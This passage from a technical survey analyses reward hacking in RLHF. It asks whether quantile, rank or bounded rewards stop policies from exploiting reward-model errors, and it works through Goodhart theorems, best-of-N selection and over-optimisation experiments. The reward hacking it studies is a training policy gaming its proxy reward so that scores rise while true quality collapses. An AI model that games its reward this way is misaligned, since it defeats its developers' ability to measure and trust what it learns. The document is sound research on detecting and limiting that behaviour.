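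The strongest theoretical support for limiting rewards comes from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and ask whether a KL penalty is enough to keep the error from doing harm. The answer depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if

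$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{ax}\, P(U > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0,$$

so that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as small as anyone likes. To construct one, pick a high threshold $t$. Let the new policy give responses that score above $t$ with probability $c/t$, and otherwise behave as before. The rare responses add about $c$ or more to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly

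$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

The table gives this cost for a gain of about 10 points or more, first with a threshold of 1,000 and then with a threshold of 1,000,000:

| Chance that a reference response scores above $t$ | KL at $t$ = 1,000 (1% of responses) | KL at $t$ = 1,000,000 (0.001% of responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, $t^{-3}$ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, $e^{-t}$ | 9.9 | 10 |
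| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |

With a power-law tail, more extreme hacks incur a smaller penalty because the policy has to produce so few of them. As hacks become more extreme, the penalty settles at about 10 with an exponential tail and grows very large with a normal tail.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average. The proxy reward can therefore rise very high while the policy is no better than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist and score well, but not that training finds them, which Kwa and colleagues say depends on the training dynamics.

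This theorem does not apply to a quantile reward because its construction needs unbounded scores. If the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, its average quantile reward rises by at most 0.01, however extreme the response is. More generally, for any reward between 0 and 1, two policies' average rewards differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, by Pinsker's inequality. The power-law policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 could gain no more than about 0.012. Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

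The limit has to apply to each response's reward, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that puts the average proxy reward through a sigmoid and then subtracts a KL divergence penalty. A policy could still raise that average with a few extreme responses while adding almost nothing to the penalty, and the best policies under this objective would bring almost no true improvement. Quantile rewards, group ranks and fixed ceilings avoid this problem because they limit the reward for each response.

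Limits on rewards are also harmful when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer maps those profits to a fixed range, the agent is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Heavy-tailed errors do a second kind of damage that ranking cannot repair, because they also spoil the order of the responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study a true reward with an upper limit and an error independent of it. They calculate the average true reward of responses with a given score and let that score grow:

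- With normal errors, the average approaches the best possible true reward.
- With errors that have exponential tails, it levels off somewhere between the overall average and the best.
- With heavy-tailed errors such as a power law, it falls back to the overall average.

In the heavy-tailed case, a very large error is about as likely to occur on a good response as on a bad one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. The top-scoring response is therefore no better on average than one picked at random, and ranking leaves it in first place. The cap limits how often the policy gives such responses but does not improve them.

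### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters (based on the language model Pythia) and one with 7 billion (Starling). They then had a chat model write 16,000 sequences of more natural text and scored those with Starling. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on the chat model's text both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, because a single outlier was a possible sign of a heavy tail but another test was consistent with a light one.

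Sampling gives little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, and the chat model would almost never write it (its log-probability was about −1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points on average. For the same KL divergence, a policy could instead restrict itself to roughly the best one in 600,000 of its normal responses. At least for this model and this search, the extreme inputs were much too rare and scored much too low to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

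Zhang and colleagues agree that scores from open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, which is why they had to stretch the scores artificially in their main experiment. But they also describe attacks that search directly over tokens and find meaningless text with abnormally high scores, so extreme scores do exist for some models. An attacker can search for such text, whereas a policy in training has to produce it by chance before it can receive a high reward for it.

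*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales reward scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls the tail "heavy" when many responses score close to the maximum. That is nearly the opposite of the danger here, a lone response far above the rest. The paper recommends caution when choosing among responses to a heavy-tailed prompt and boldness with a light-tailed one. Quantile rewards would give every prompt the same tail in this sense.

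### Whether hacks are outliers

If the tails are light, some other mechanism must explain why reward hacking happens. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward at the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. Yet earlier experiments with small reward models found that true reward eventually falls. They attribute this to a failure of the independence assumption, because the reward model makes larger errors on some kinds of response than on others.

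In one example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. For responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, the error is also normal, with a standard deviation of 2. All other responses have no error. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, and neither the true reward nor the error has a heavy tail. But the highest scores almost all belong to mediocre responses with a large positive error, so the average true reward of the top scorers tends to 0, the same as for a random response.

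Gui and colleagues prove a more general version for normal errors whose spread depends on quality. The responses at the very top of the ranking are of the kind with the widest spread of errors. If that kind is worse than average, choosing the top-scoring response does worse than choosing at random. These are errors in the ordering, and they can occur even when the scores involved are close to the others.

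Tests by Gui and colleagues on real reward models support the same conclusion. They paired 13 reward models with five tasks that have checkable answers, for 65 combinations, and used 32 responses per prompt. In six combinations, all on the same programming task, the responses in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. They then tested what could predict the cases in which choosing from fewer samples helps. The reward model's accuracy at ranking responses predicted them well, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spread of the top scores did not, scoring 0.36 with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.59.

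*Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise traces over-optimisation mainly to errors among high-reward responses. In its calculations, a proxy that is inaccurate for these responses can look acceptable while the policy stays close to the reference, but the policy's win rate collapses as the KL divergence grows. This collapse requires ranking errors near the top, which can occur without a huge score.

Direct measurements of how hacked responses score are scarce. *HARVE* (2026) includes a benchmark that pairs a good response with a hacked one for the same prompt. Eight open reward models scored the hacked response below the good one in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average. There were large exceptions, including one model that preferred the good response only 21% of the time when the hack removed an answer's hedges. The benchmark probably understates how highly hacks score in training, because training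 amplifies the ones that score well and drops the rest. But its results record only which response scored higher, not by how much, so they cannot show that the successful hacks are outliers.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that hacked responses are outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets. They train a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and the hacked responses lie far from normal ones in that compressed space. A response can be an outlier in this space and still have an ordinary score. They also note that the pattern does not appear in standard reward models.

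The cap helps less if hacks are not outliers. In a variation on the earlier calculation, the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution, and the hack still fills the top 0.1% but no longer stands apart from the rest. At a KL divergence of 1.3, the best policy under raw scores gives the hack 7% of the time, compared with 27% when the hack was an outlier and 1% under quantile rewards. At a KL divergence of 3.6, the hack's share is 34% under raw scores and 9.5% under quantile rewards. At 5.9, the shares are nearly equal, at 64% and 63%. With light tails, ranking therefore helps while the policy is still close to the reference, but the benefit is gone by the time the hack makes up most of the responses.

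## Whether the incentive stops growing: fixed reference samples and live groups

A quantile reward cannot exceed 1, which is where the 1/β cap comes from. Whether the incentive stops growing there depends on which responses set the quantile. Once a response outscores every response in a fixed sample from the reference policy, raising its score further adds no reward. But when the quantile is computed within the response's own group, drawn live from the current policy, some response always ranks first, so training always favours some responses over others.

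### A fixed sample from the reference policy

Balashankar and colleagues store 100 responses for each prompt. A response that outscores all of them gets a reward of 1, and a higher score doesn't increase that reward. If a hack and an excellent honest response both outscore all 100, they get the same reward even if the reward model scores the hack far higher, so training on that prompt doesn't favor the hack.

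The drawback is that a good response and the best possible response also tie. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once a model has improved drastically beyond its reference policy.

How soon this happens depends on $\beta$ and on the number of stored responses, $K$. A response reaches the ceiling when it outscores all $K$ of them, which a response at quantile $u$ does with probability $u^K$. At the KL-penalised optimum for the plain quantile reward, the share of responses at the ceiling is about $1/(1+K\beta)$. With 100 stored responses, that is 9% after light training ($\beta = 0.1$), 50% at $\beta = 0.01$ and 91% after heavy training ($\beta = 0.001$).

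The reward reaches its ceiling much sooner with smaller samples. Matrenok and colleagues used one stored response per prompt for their best chat models on one dataset, and three on the other. With one stored response, the reward is either 0 or 1, and half of the reference policy's responses already get 1. Even so, adding more stored responses barely improved the results when the training responses came from a stronger model, because nearly all of those responses outscored the reference policy's.

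Coarse rewards can work because a network learns from many prompts at once. A type of response that wins on 98% of prompts earns 0.98 on average, even if each reward is 0 or 1. For the same reason, hacks and honest responses rarely earn exactly the same average reward. If hacks always win and honest responses win 98% of the time, hacks earn 0.02 more on average.

That small gap stays small only if the training method doesn't rescale it, and standard GRPO does, by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of eight has seven honest responses with a reward of 0.98 and one hack with a reward of 1. The hack's advantage is then +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each honest response gets −0.38. If the honest responses also had a reward of exactly 1, every advantage would be zero. Balashankar and colleagues avoid the problem by training with PPO, and Matrenok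 and colleagues by fitting the policy directly to the formula for the optimum. GRPO's rescaling may also help explain why Fu and colleagues' bounded reward helped less under GRPO than under PPO.

### A live group

In Choi and colleagues' GOPO, advantages run from +2 to −2 at every step, whether the group contains eight poor responses or eight excellent ones. If the order within a group is random, the advantages cancel out over many groups. But training keeps rewarding any feature that consistently raises a response's rank, as long as some responses lack it.

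A model with two types of response shows how large that reward is. Suppose a share $p$ of the current policy's responses are hacks, every hack outranks every honest response, and the order within each type is random. A hack beats all the honest responses and half of the other hacks, while an honest response beats half of the other honest responses and no hacks. In a large group, their expected win rates are

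$$W_{\text{hack}} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}, \qquad W_{\text{honest}} = \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad W_{\text{hack}} - W_{\text{honest}} = \frac12 .$$

The share $p$ cancels out. Hacks have the same advantage over honest responses when they make up 1% of the policy's output as when they make up 99%. (In a group of eight that contains both types, the average gap is 4/7, again regardless of how many are hacks.)

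Against a fixed sample that hacks always beat, the gap is 1 minus the honest response's quantile. It shrinks as the honest responses improve:

| Honest responses' quantile under the reference policy | Gap, fixed sample | Gap, live group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ranking against fixed reference samples and ranking within a live group create the same incentive to hack at the start of training, when the current policy is the reference policy. The incentives diverge as the policy improves. By the time honest responses reach the 98th percentile of the reference samples, the incentive is 25 times as large in a live group as with fixed samples.

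A KL penalty can still stop the hack from taking over. Vojnovic and Yun describe where training settles when the reward is the win rate against the current policy and the penalty refers to a fixed reference policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{W_\pi(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $W_\pi$ is the response's expected win rate against $\pi$ itself. With a gap of ½, the odds of a hack over an honest response end up at their starting value times $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is 148 at $\beta = 0.1$. With a fixed sample and honest responses at the 98th percentile, the factor is $e^{0.02/\beta}$, or 1.22. At $\beta = 0.01$ the factors are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ and 7.4. In a live group, then, the penalty alone holds the hack back, and it stops being much of an obstacle at the values of $\beta$ that researchers often use.

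Unlike the average honest response, one that beats every other honest response gets almost as much reward as a hack while hacks are rare, because its win rate is $1-p$. Its reward falls as hacks spread, even though its quality hasn't changed. Its average GOPO advantage is $2 - 4p$, which turns negative once hacks make up more than half of the responses, and training then makes even the best honest response less likely.

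The ranked reward doesn't show these changes. Every win in a group is another response's loss, so the average win rate is ½ at every step, whether the policy is improving, not changing or hacking more. Detecting the changes requires another measure, such as the raw scores or, better, an independent judge.

Live groups also have an advantage. The same constant gap of ½ applies if the two types are "good" and "excellent" instead of "honest" and "hack", so a live group keeps rewarding "excellent" over "good" long after a fixed sample has stopped distinguishing them.

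Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods directly in *RRC*. They use a reward model that judges responses in pairs, and count a response's wins against either the other seven in its group or eight responses from a fixed reference policy. They argue for the fixed comparison because in a live group, a response can lose reward just because the other responses have improved, which they expect to make training less stable.

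Wang and colleagues found little difference between comparing against fixed reference samples and comparing within a live group. They tested open-ended chat on three benchmarks. With the larger of two reward models and a Llama policy that reasons before answering, the fixed comparison scored 39.4 to the live group's 38.7 on AlpacaEval 2, 11.0 to 9.0 on ArenaHardV2 and 58.1 to 56.6 on WildBench. With the smaller reward model, the live group was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2, at 36.4 to 35.8. These results are weak evidence about reward hacking because Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps and reported the version that did best on validation prompts, so a late collapse would not show up. They also trained with GRPO, which rescales the rewards from the fixed comparison within each group and so removes much of the difference between the methods.

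### Transforms that change the slope at the top

Applying a further function to the quantile $u$ changes how much reward the top-ranked responses get. Balashankar and colleagues use $e^{10u}$, which gives them more, for users who keep the best of four responses. For an attacker who draws several responses and keeps the most harmful, they recommend functions such as $-e^{-10u}$, because the worst responses then matter most. Others use $\log u$ because it links the KL-penalised objective to best-of-N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without ties, the optimum for $\log u$ is exactly the distribution of best-of-N responses, with $N = 1 + 1/\beta$.

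The gain from a top-ranked hack depends on the function's slope near $u = 1$, which sets the value of the last few places. When $\beta$ is small, the largest possible multiplier for a response is roughly this slope divided by $\beta$. The slope of $e^{10u}$ is $10e^{10u}$, or about 220,000 at the top, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the cap rises from 10 for the plain quantile to about 2.2 million. Much of this increase comes from the function's larger scale. Dividing the function by its largest value, so that it peaks at 1 like the plain quantile, lowers the cap to 88.

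Comparing policies at the same KL divergence removes the effect of scale altogether. The table does this for a hack that starts as the top 0.1% of the reference policy's responses:

| Reward | Slope at the median | Slope at the top | Hack's share, KL = 1.3 | Hack's share, KL = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-e^{-10u}$ | 0.07 | 0.0005 | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| $\log u$ | 2 | 1 | 0.9% | 9.4% |
| $u$ | 1 | 1 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
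| $e^{10u}$ | 1,484 | 220,000 | 2.6% | 10.6% |

At the lower divergence, the hack's share under $e^{10u}$ is more than two and a half times its share under the plain quantile, but still far below the 27% that an outlying hack reached under raw scores at this divergence. At the higher divergence, the choice of function hardly matters. This agrees with a proof by Matrenok and colleagues that, for small enough $\beta$, all strictly increasing functions with a finite value at the top lead to essentially the same optimum.

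The slope of $\log u$ is $1/u$, so it falls from 100 at the first percentile to 2 at the median and 1 at the top. The logarithm therefore puts most of the incentive into avoiding bad responses, the opposite of $e^{10u}$. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis, together with the use of ranks alone, makes the reward more robust to hacking. But against a hack at the very top, the logarithm adds almost nothing to the plain quantile, because both have a slope of 1 there. At $\beta = 0.1$, the cap is 11 for the logarithm and 10 for the plain quantile. Any benefit would have to come from hacks that rank lower. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that the logarithm slightly reduced performance.

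Each of these functions gives equal rewards to two responses that both outscore the whole stored sample. But $e^{10u}$ gives a larger reward for outscoring it. With 100 stored responses, beating the highest-scoring one is worth 9.5% of the full range of rewards under $e^{10u}$, compared with 1% under the plain quantile.

### Refreshing the reference responses

Matrenok and colleagues suggest replacing a fixed sample that has become too easy with a new one drawn from the current policy. They point out that many training pipelines already work in rounds, with a new reference policy each time. But two things can change between rounds, and they affect a hack differently.

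The KL penalty's reference policy can be reset during training. In a small simulation, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) resets it every 100 steps, and the reward keeps improving beyond what a fixed reference allows. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each exact update multiplies the odds of a correct response by $e^{1/\beta}$ when rewards are 0 or 1. With quantile rewards from an unchanged sample, each update multiplies the odds of a hack at the top quantile, relative to an honest response at quantile $u$, by $e^{(1-u)/\beta}$. If both are at the top, the factor is 1, and no number of resets will favour the hack.

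The other is the sample that sets the quantiles. Replacing it breaks the tie, because the new sample contains the policy's improved honest responses, and the hack outscores those too. The formula for the hack's share after one round, $1 - e^{-q/\beta}$, then applies again in each round, with the latest share as $q$. For a hack that starts at 0.1%, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a new KL reference every round, the shares are:

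| Round | Original sample kept | Sample refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 61% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 99.8% |

The hack gains about one percentage point per round with the original sample, but with refreshed samples its share grows about tenfold per round until it dominates. An excellent type of honest response would spread just as fast if it ranked highest, which is the reason to refresh the samples.

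BOND trains a policy to produce directly what best-of-N would select from an "anchor" policy. Its iterative version regularly replaces the anchor with the current policy, which refreshes the samples. Sessa and colleagues point out that $M$ rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to a single best-of-$N^M$. With $N = 2$, a top-ranked hack that starts at 0.1% of responses would reach 3% after five exact rounds and 64% after ten. Making the hack a thousand times rarer would delay it by only ten rounds.

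In the experiment on summarising news articles, the reward levelled off early with a fixed anchor, and sooner for smaller $N$. It kept rising when the anchor changed every 1,000 steps. Both versions reached about the same reward for a given KL divergence from the original policy, so refreshing the anchor mainly let training move further along the same reward–KL curve. The reward model that guided training also produced these scores, so they don't show how much of the later gain was real improvement.

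The practical version, J-BOND, moves its anchor slightly at every step, as a running average of the policy's weights. It draws two anchor responses per prompt and penalises a new response only if it scores below both. On average this reward is proportional to $-(1-u)^2$, which levels off as $u$ approaches 1, so by itself it gives a hack little advantage over a very good response. But J-BOND also trains the policy to imitate the better-scoring anchor response, which in the two-type model is a hack whenever at least one of the two is a hack. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

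## The case against: a hack that is ranked first still earns the maximum

Ranking limits how much a hack can gain from a very high score, but it doesn't change the hack's position. If the reward model scores a hack above every honest response, any transform that preserves order still gives the hack the largest reward available.

To put this exactly, let $y_\star$ be the truly best response to a prompt and $y_{\text{bad}}$ a poor one. Shang and colleagues show that maximising the reward can lead to hacking when

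$$r(y_{\text{bad}}) > r(y_\star).$$

If $T$ is strictly increasing, then $T(r(y_{\text{bad}})) > T(r(y_\star))$ holds exactly when $r(y_{\text{bad}}) > r(y_\star)$ does. The inequality also doesn't require an extreme score. Shang and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a lead of 0.01 satisfies the inequality as well as a lead of 2. A quantile reward computed from a stored sample can at best turn the hack's lead into a tie, which happens when both responses outscore the whole sample.

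One reply is that many hacks are partly magnitude errors, which ranking does correct, but a moderate bias can still earn nearly the full reward. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a fixed bonus for some flourish, such as a closing compliment. Bonuses of 0.5, 2 and 10 lift a median response to the 69th percentile, the 98th percentile and the very top, which are quantile gains of 0.19, 0.48 and 0.50. Ranking therefore removes nearly all the extra reward from raising the bonus from 2 to 10, but a bonus of 2 already moves the response above almost all the others and earns almost the full gain.

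### Best-of-N uses only the order

Best-of-N sampling directly tests how much ranking protects against reward hacking, because replacing the scores with ranks or quantiles doesn't change which sample it picks. If reward hacking came only from the size of the scores, it would not occur in best-of-N.

Let $t(u)$ be the average true reward of responses whose proxy score is at quantile $u$. Without ties, the average true reward of best-of-N is

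$$J(N) = \int_0^1 t(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

This formula depends only on the order of the scores. As $N$ grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ concentrates on roughly the top $1/N$ of the ranking, so heavy selection yields the actual quality of the top-ranked responses, high or low.

Suppose again that a hack makes up the top 0.1% of the reference policy's responses. Give the hack a true reward of 0, and every other response a true reward equal to its quantile. Best-of-N picks the hack whenever it appears among the $N$ draws, which has probability $1 - 0.999^N$:

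| N | KL divergence | Hack's share | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

True reward peaks at 31 draws and then collapses, while the average quantile keeps rising towards 1. This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and its only error is ranking one rare kind of response first.

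The shares of 1.0%, 9.5% and 63% also appeared earlier, for training on the plain quantile reward at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.01 and 0.001. They match because a policy trained to the KL-penalised optimum behaves much like best-of-N with $N$ near $1/\beta$. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study a version of best-of-N that draws the number of responses from a Poisson distribution. They calculate that, at the same average quantile, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the optimum's. Evidence of hacking under best-of-N therefore also counts against quantile rewards in training.

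### What best-of-N experiments found

The standard experiment on this question comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed far more preference labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

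Under best-of-N, the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form using runs with $N$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for $N$ up to 60,000. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $N$, the decline can take a very large number of draws. For example, if the peak came at $N = 32$, the whole gain would be gone at about $N = 60{,}000$.

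Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies' scores after the experiments and note that this "does not affect BoN [best-of-n sampling] at all".

One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Drawing more responses led to a bore hole and then a pothole, whose proxy scores of 0.90 and 0.95 were barely ahead of the tornado's. However, the gold model is unreliable on a single answer, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

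Gao and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, which uses the size of the scores. The gold scores under PPO and best-of-N looked similar when plotted against the proxy score, and PPO reached the higher peak. This is evidence against the idea that hacking comes mainly from the size of the scores, at least for these reward models.

Random noise in the scores would not explain the decline either. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

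$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The fraction never becomes negative, so noise of this kind slows improvement without reversing it. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep applying this rule to answers that are already too long.

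More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used much larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and measured how the peak gold score depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, this form fitted best-of-N and a method that weights responses by the exponential of their raw scores about equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.992 and 0.991.

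Their theory gives a reason to expect little from transforms. They assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof covers any use of the comparison data, so the limit holds for raw scores, ranks and every other transform. A transform can change how a policy uses that data, but it cannot add information about which responses are better.

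### How bad the selected responses can be

Khalaf and colleagues ask where best-of-N should stop. They call the value of $N$ at which true reward starts to fall the *hacking threshold*, and show that it satisfies

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + N \ln u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + N\ln u$ is positive only for $u > e^{-1/N}$, roughly the top $1/N$ of the ranking. Drawing one more response therefore helps as long as the responses in that top slice, which is about the top 1% at $N = 100$, are better on a weighted average than those below it. The method for finding the threshold starts by converting the proxy scores to percentiles, so the threshold exists even after the transform.

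Khalaf and colleagues describe hacking as inevitable, which is too strong, because their own analysis also allows true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They also state that any bounded true reward changes direction at most once, but this requires a further condition, such as true quality that itself changes direction at most once along the ranking. For example, suppose the top millionth of responses are excellent and the rest of the top thousandth are hacks. Best-of-N would then improve, collapse at around a thousand draws, and recover after several million.

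They also test the effect of errors confined to the top of the ranking. They collected 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even with only the top 5% affected, true reward rose and then fell as $N$ grew. From about $N = 50$, a tuned softer rule, which chooses among the $N$ responses at random but favours high scores, gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

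Limiting the range of the rewards does not prevent this kind of loss, as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove. Their true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Apart from logarithmic factors, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N, compared with a good alternative policy, grows like

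$$\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

If all the error falls on a fraction $1/N$ of the responses, the reward model can overrate each of them by $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$ while its overall error stays at $\varepsilon$. If these responses rank first, best-of-N picks one of them about 63% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and $N = 1{,}000$, the reward model can overrate the selected hack by 0.32. This amount grows with $N$ until it spans the whole scale at $N = 10{,}000$, where the limit on rewards stops it.

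The quantity $\varepsilon$ also includes magnitude errors, which make no difference to best-of-N. A reward model that ranks responses correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong can have a large $\varepsilon$ and cause no loss. The worst cases for best-of-N must therefore include ordering errors.

Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as $N$ increased. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Ray Chowdhury (2026) used the same setup with four reward models and three sets of questions. At $N = 4{,}096$, Best-of-N lowered accuracy relative to the base model in four of the twelve combinations, by 1.9% to 12.7%, and raised it in the other eight. With one Llama-based reward model, accuracy rose by 10.8% on the MATH problems but fell by 12.7% on mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU test, so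 whether that model's top choices are hacks evidently depends on the task.

Jain and colleagues define the *hacking gap* as the reward model's average error on the responses that a policy selects. They prove that, with normally distributed errors, the gap under best-of-N grows without limit as N increases, but slowly. The largest of 100 independent errors averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 1,000 averages 3.2.

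The hacking gap is a poor way to judge a rank transform, though. If true reward lies between 0 and 1 and quantiles replace the proxy scores, the gap cannot exceed 1, but best-of-N still selects the same responses. A large gap doesn't prove harm either, because independent normal noise can make the gap grow while true reward also rises.

The win rate has a similar problem when the reward model is the judge. Jain and colleagues point out that best-of-N beats a random reference response with probability $N/(N+1)$, so at $N = 99$ it wins 99% of the time, whether the reward model is excellent or useless. A rising average quantile during training therefore does not show that the policy is getting better.

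### Stopping before the fall

Defenders of bounded rewards can reply that a cap delays the decline in true reward. If the hack spreads slowly, the policy can gain most of the real improvement first, provided that a KL penalty or a human operator then stops training. The table for the 0.1% hack supports this, since true reward reached 0.94 before it fell. When the hack is an outlier, ranking also keeps its share far below what raw scores would produce at the same KL divergence.

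Gao and colleagues' PPO runs suggest that a KL penalty by itself helps only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold score once they had moved equally far. A larger penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

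Stopping at the right point requires information that the ranked reward does not provide. Khalaf and colleagues get it by scoring a sample of responses with a stronger judge. Huang and colleagues note that the safe number of draws may be impossible to know, especially for a single prompt. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but the right starting value still depends on the task.

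Caution also reduces the gains from a good reward model. Jain and colleagues tested a softened best-of-N that adds random noise to the scores before choosing a response. On GSM8K with their weakest reward model, it turned a 5.2% loss into a 0.3% gain. On MMLU with their largest reward model, it cut an 8.4% gain to 3.4%.

Another option is to change the penalty and keep the scores. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which charges more for making a rare response very common. If $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the resulting policy is

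$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

Under this method, each response's multiplier grows linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1, no multiplier can exceed about $1/\beta$, which is close to the cap that a quantile reward gives under a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed $\beta$, the method's guaranteed performance does not fall as the number of draws grows. In their experiments, its accuracy stayed almost level where that of best-of-N declined. The method works by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference policy, but a top-ranked hack still gets the largest multiplier.

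### Errors among the highest-ranked responses

An ordering error does most damage near the top of the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* makes this exact for reward models whose errors are all errors of order. Spread the true rewards evenly from 0 to 1, and let the proxy shuffle the responses without changing the overall distribution of scores. If $q(u)$ is the true reward of the response that the proxy places at quantile $u$, the KL-penalised optimum has an average true reward of

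$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}.$$

The KL divergence depends only on $\beta$, so reward models with different mistakes move the policy equally far. The exponential gives the top of the ranking most of the weight. The table applies the formula to three reward models that reverse the order within one part of the ranking:

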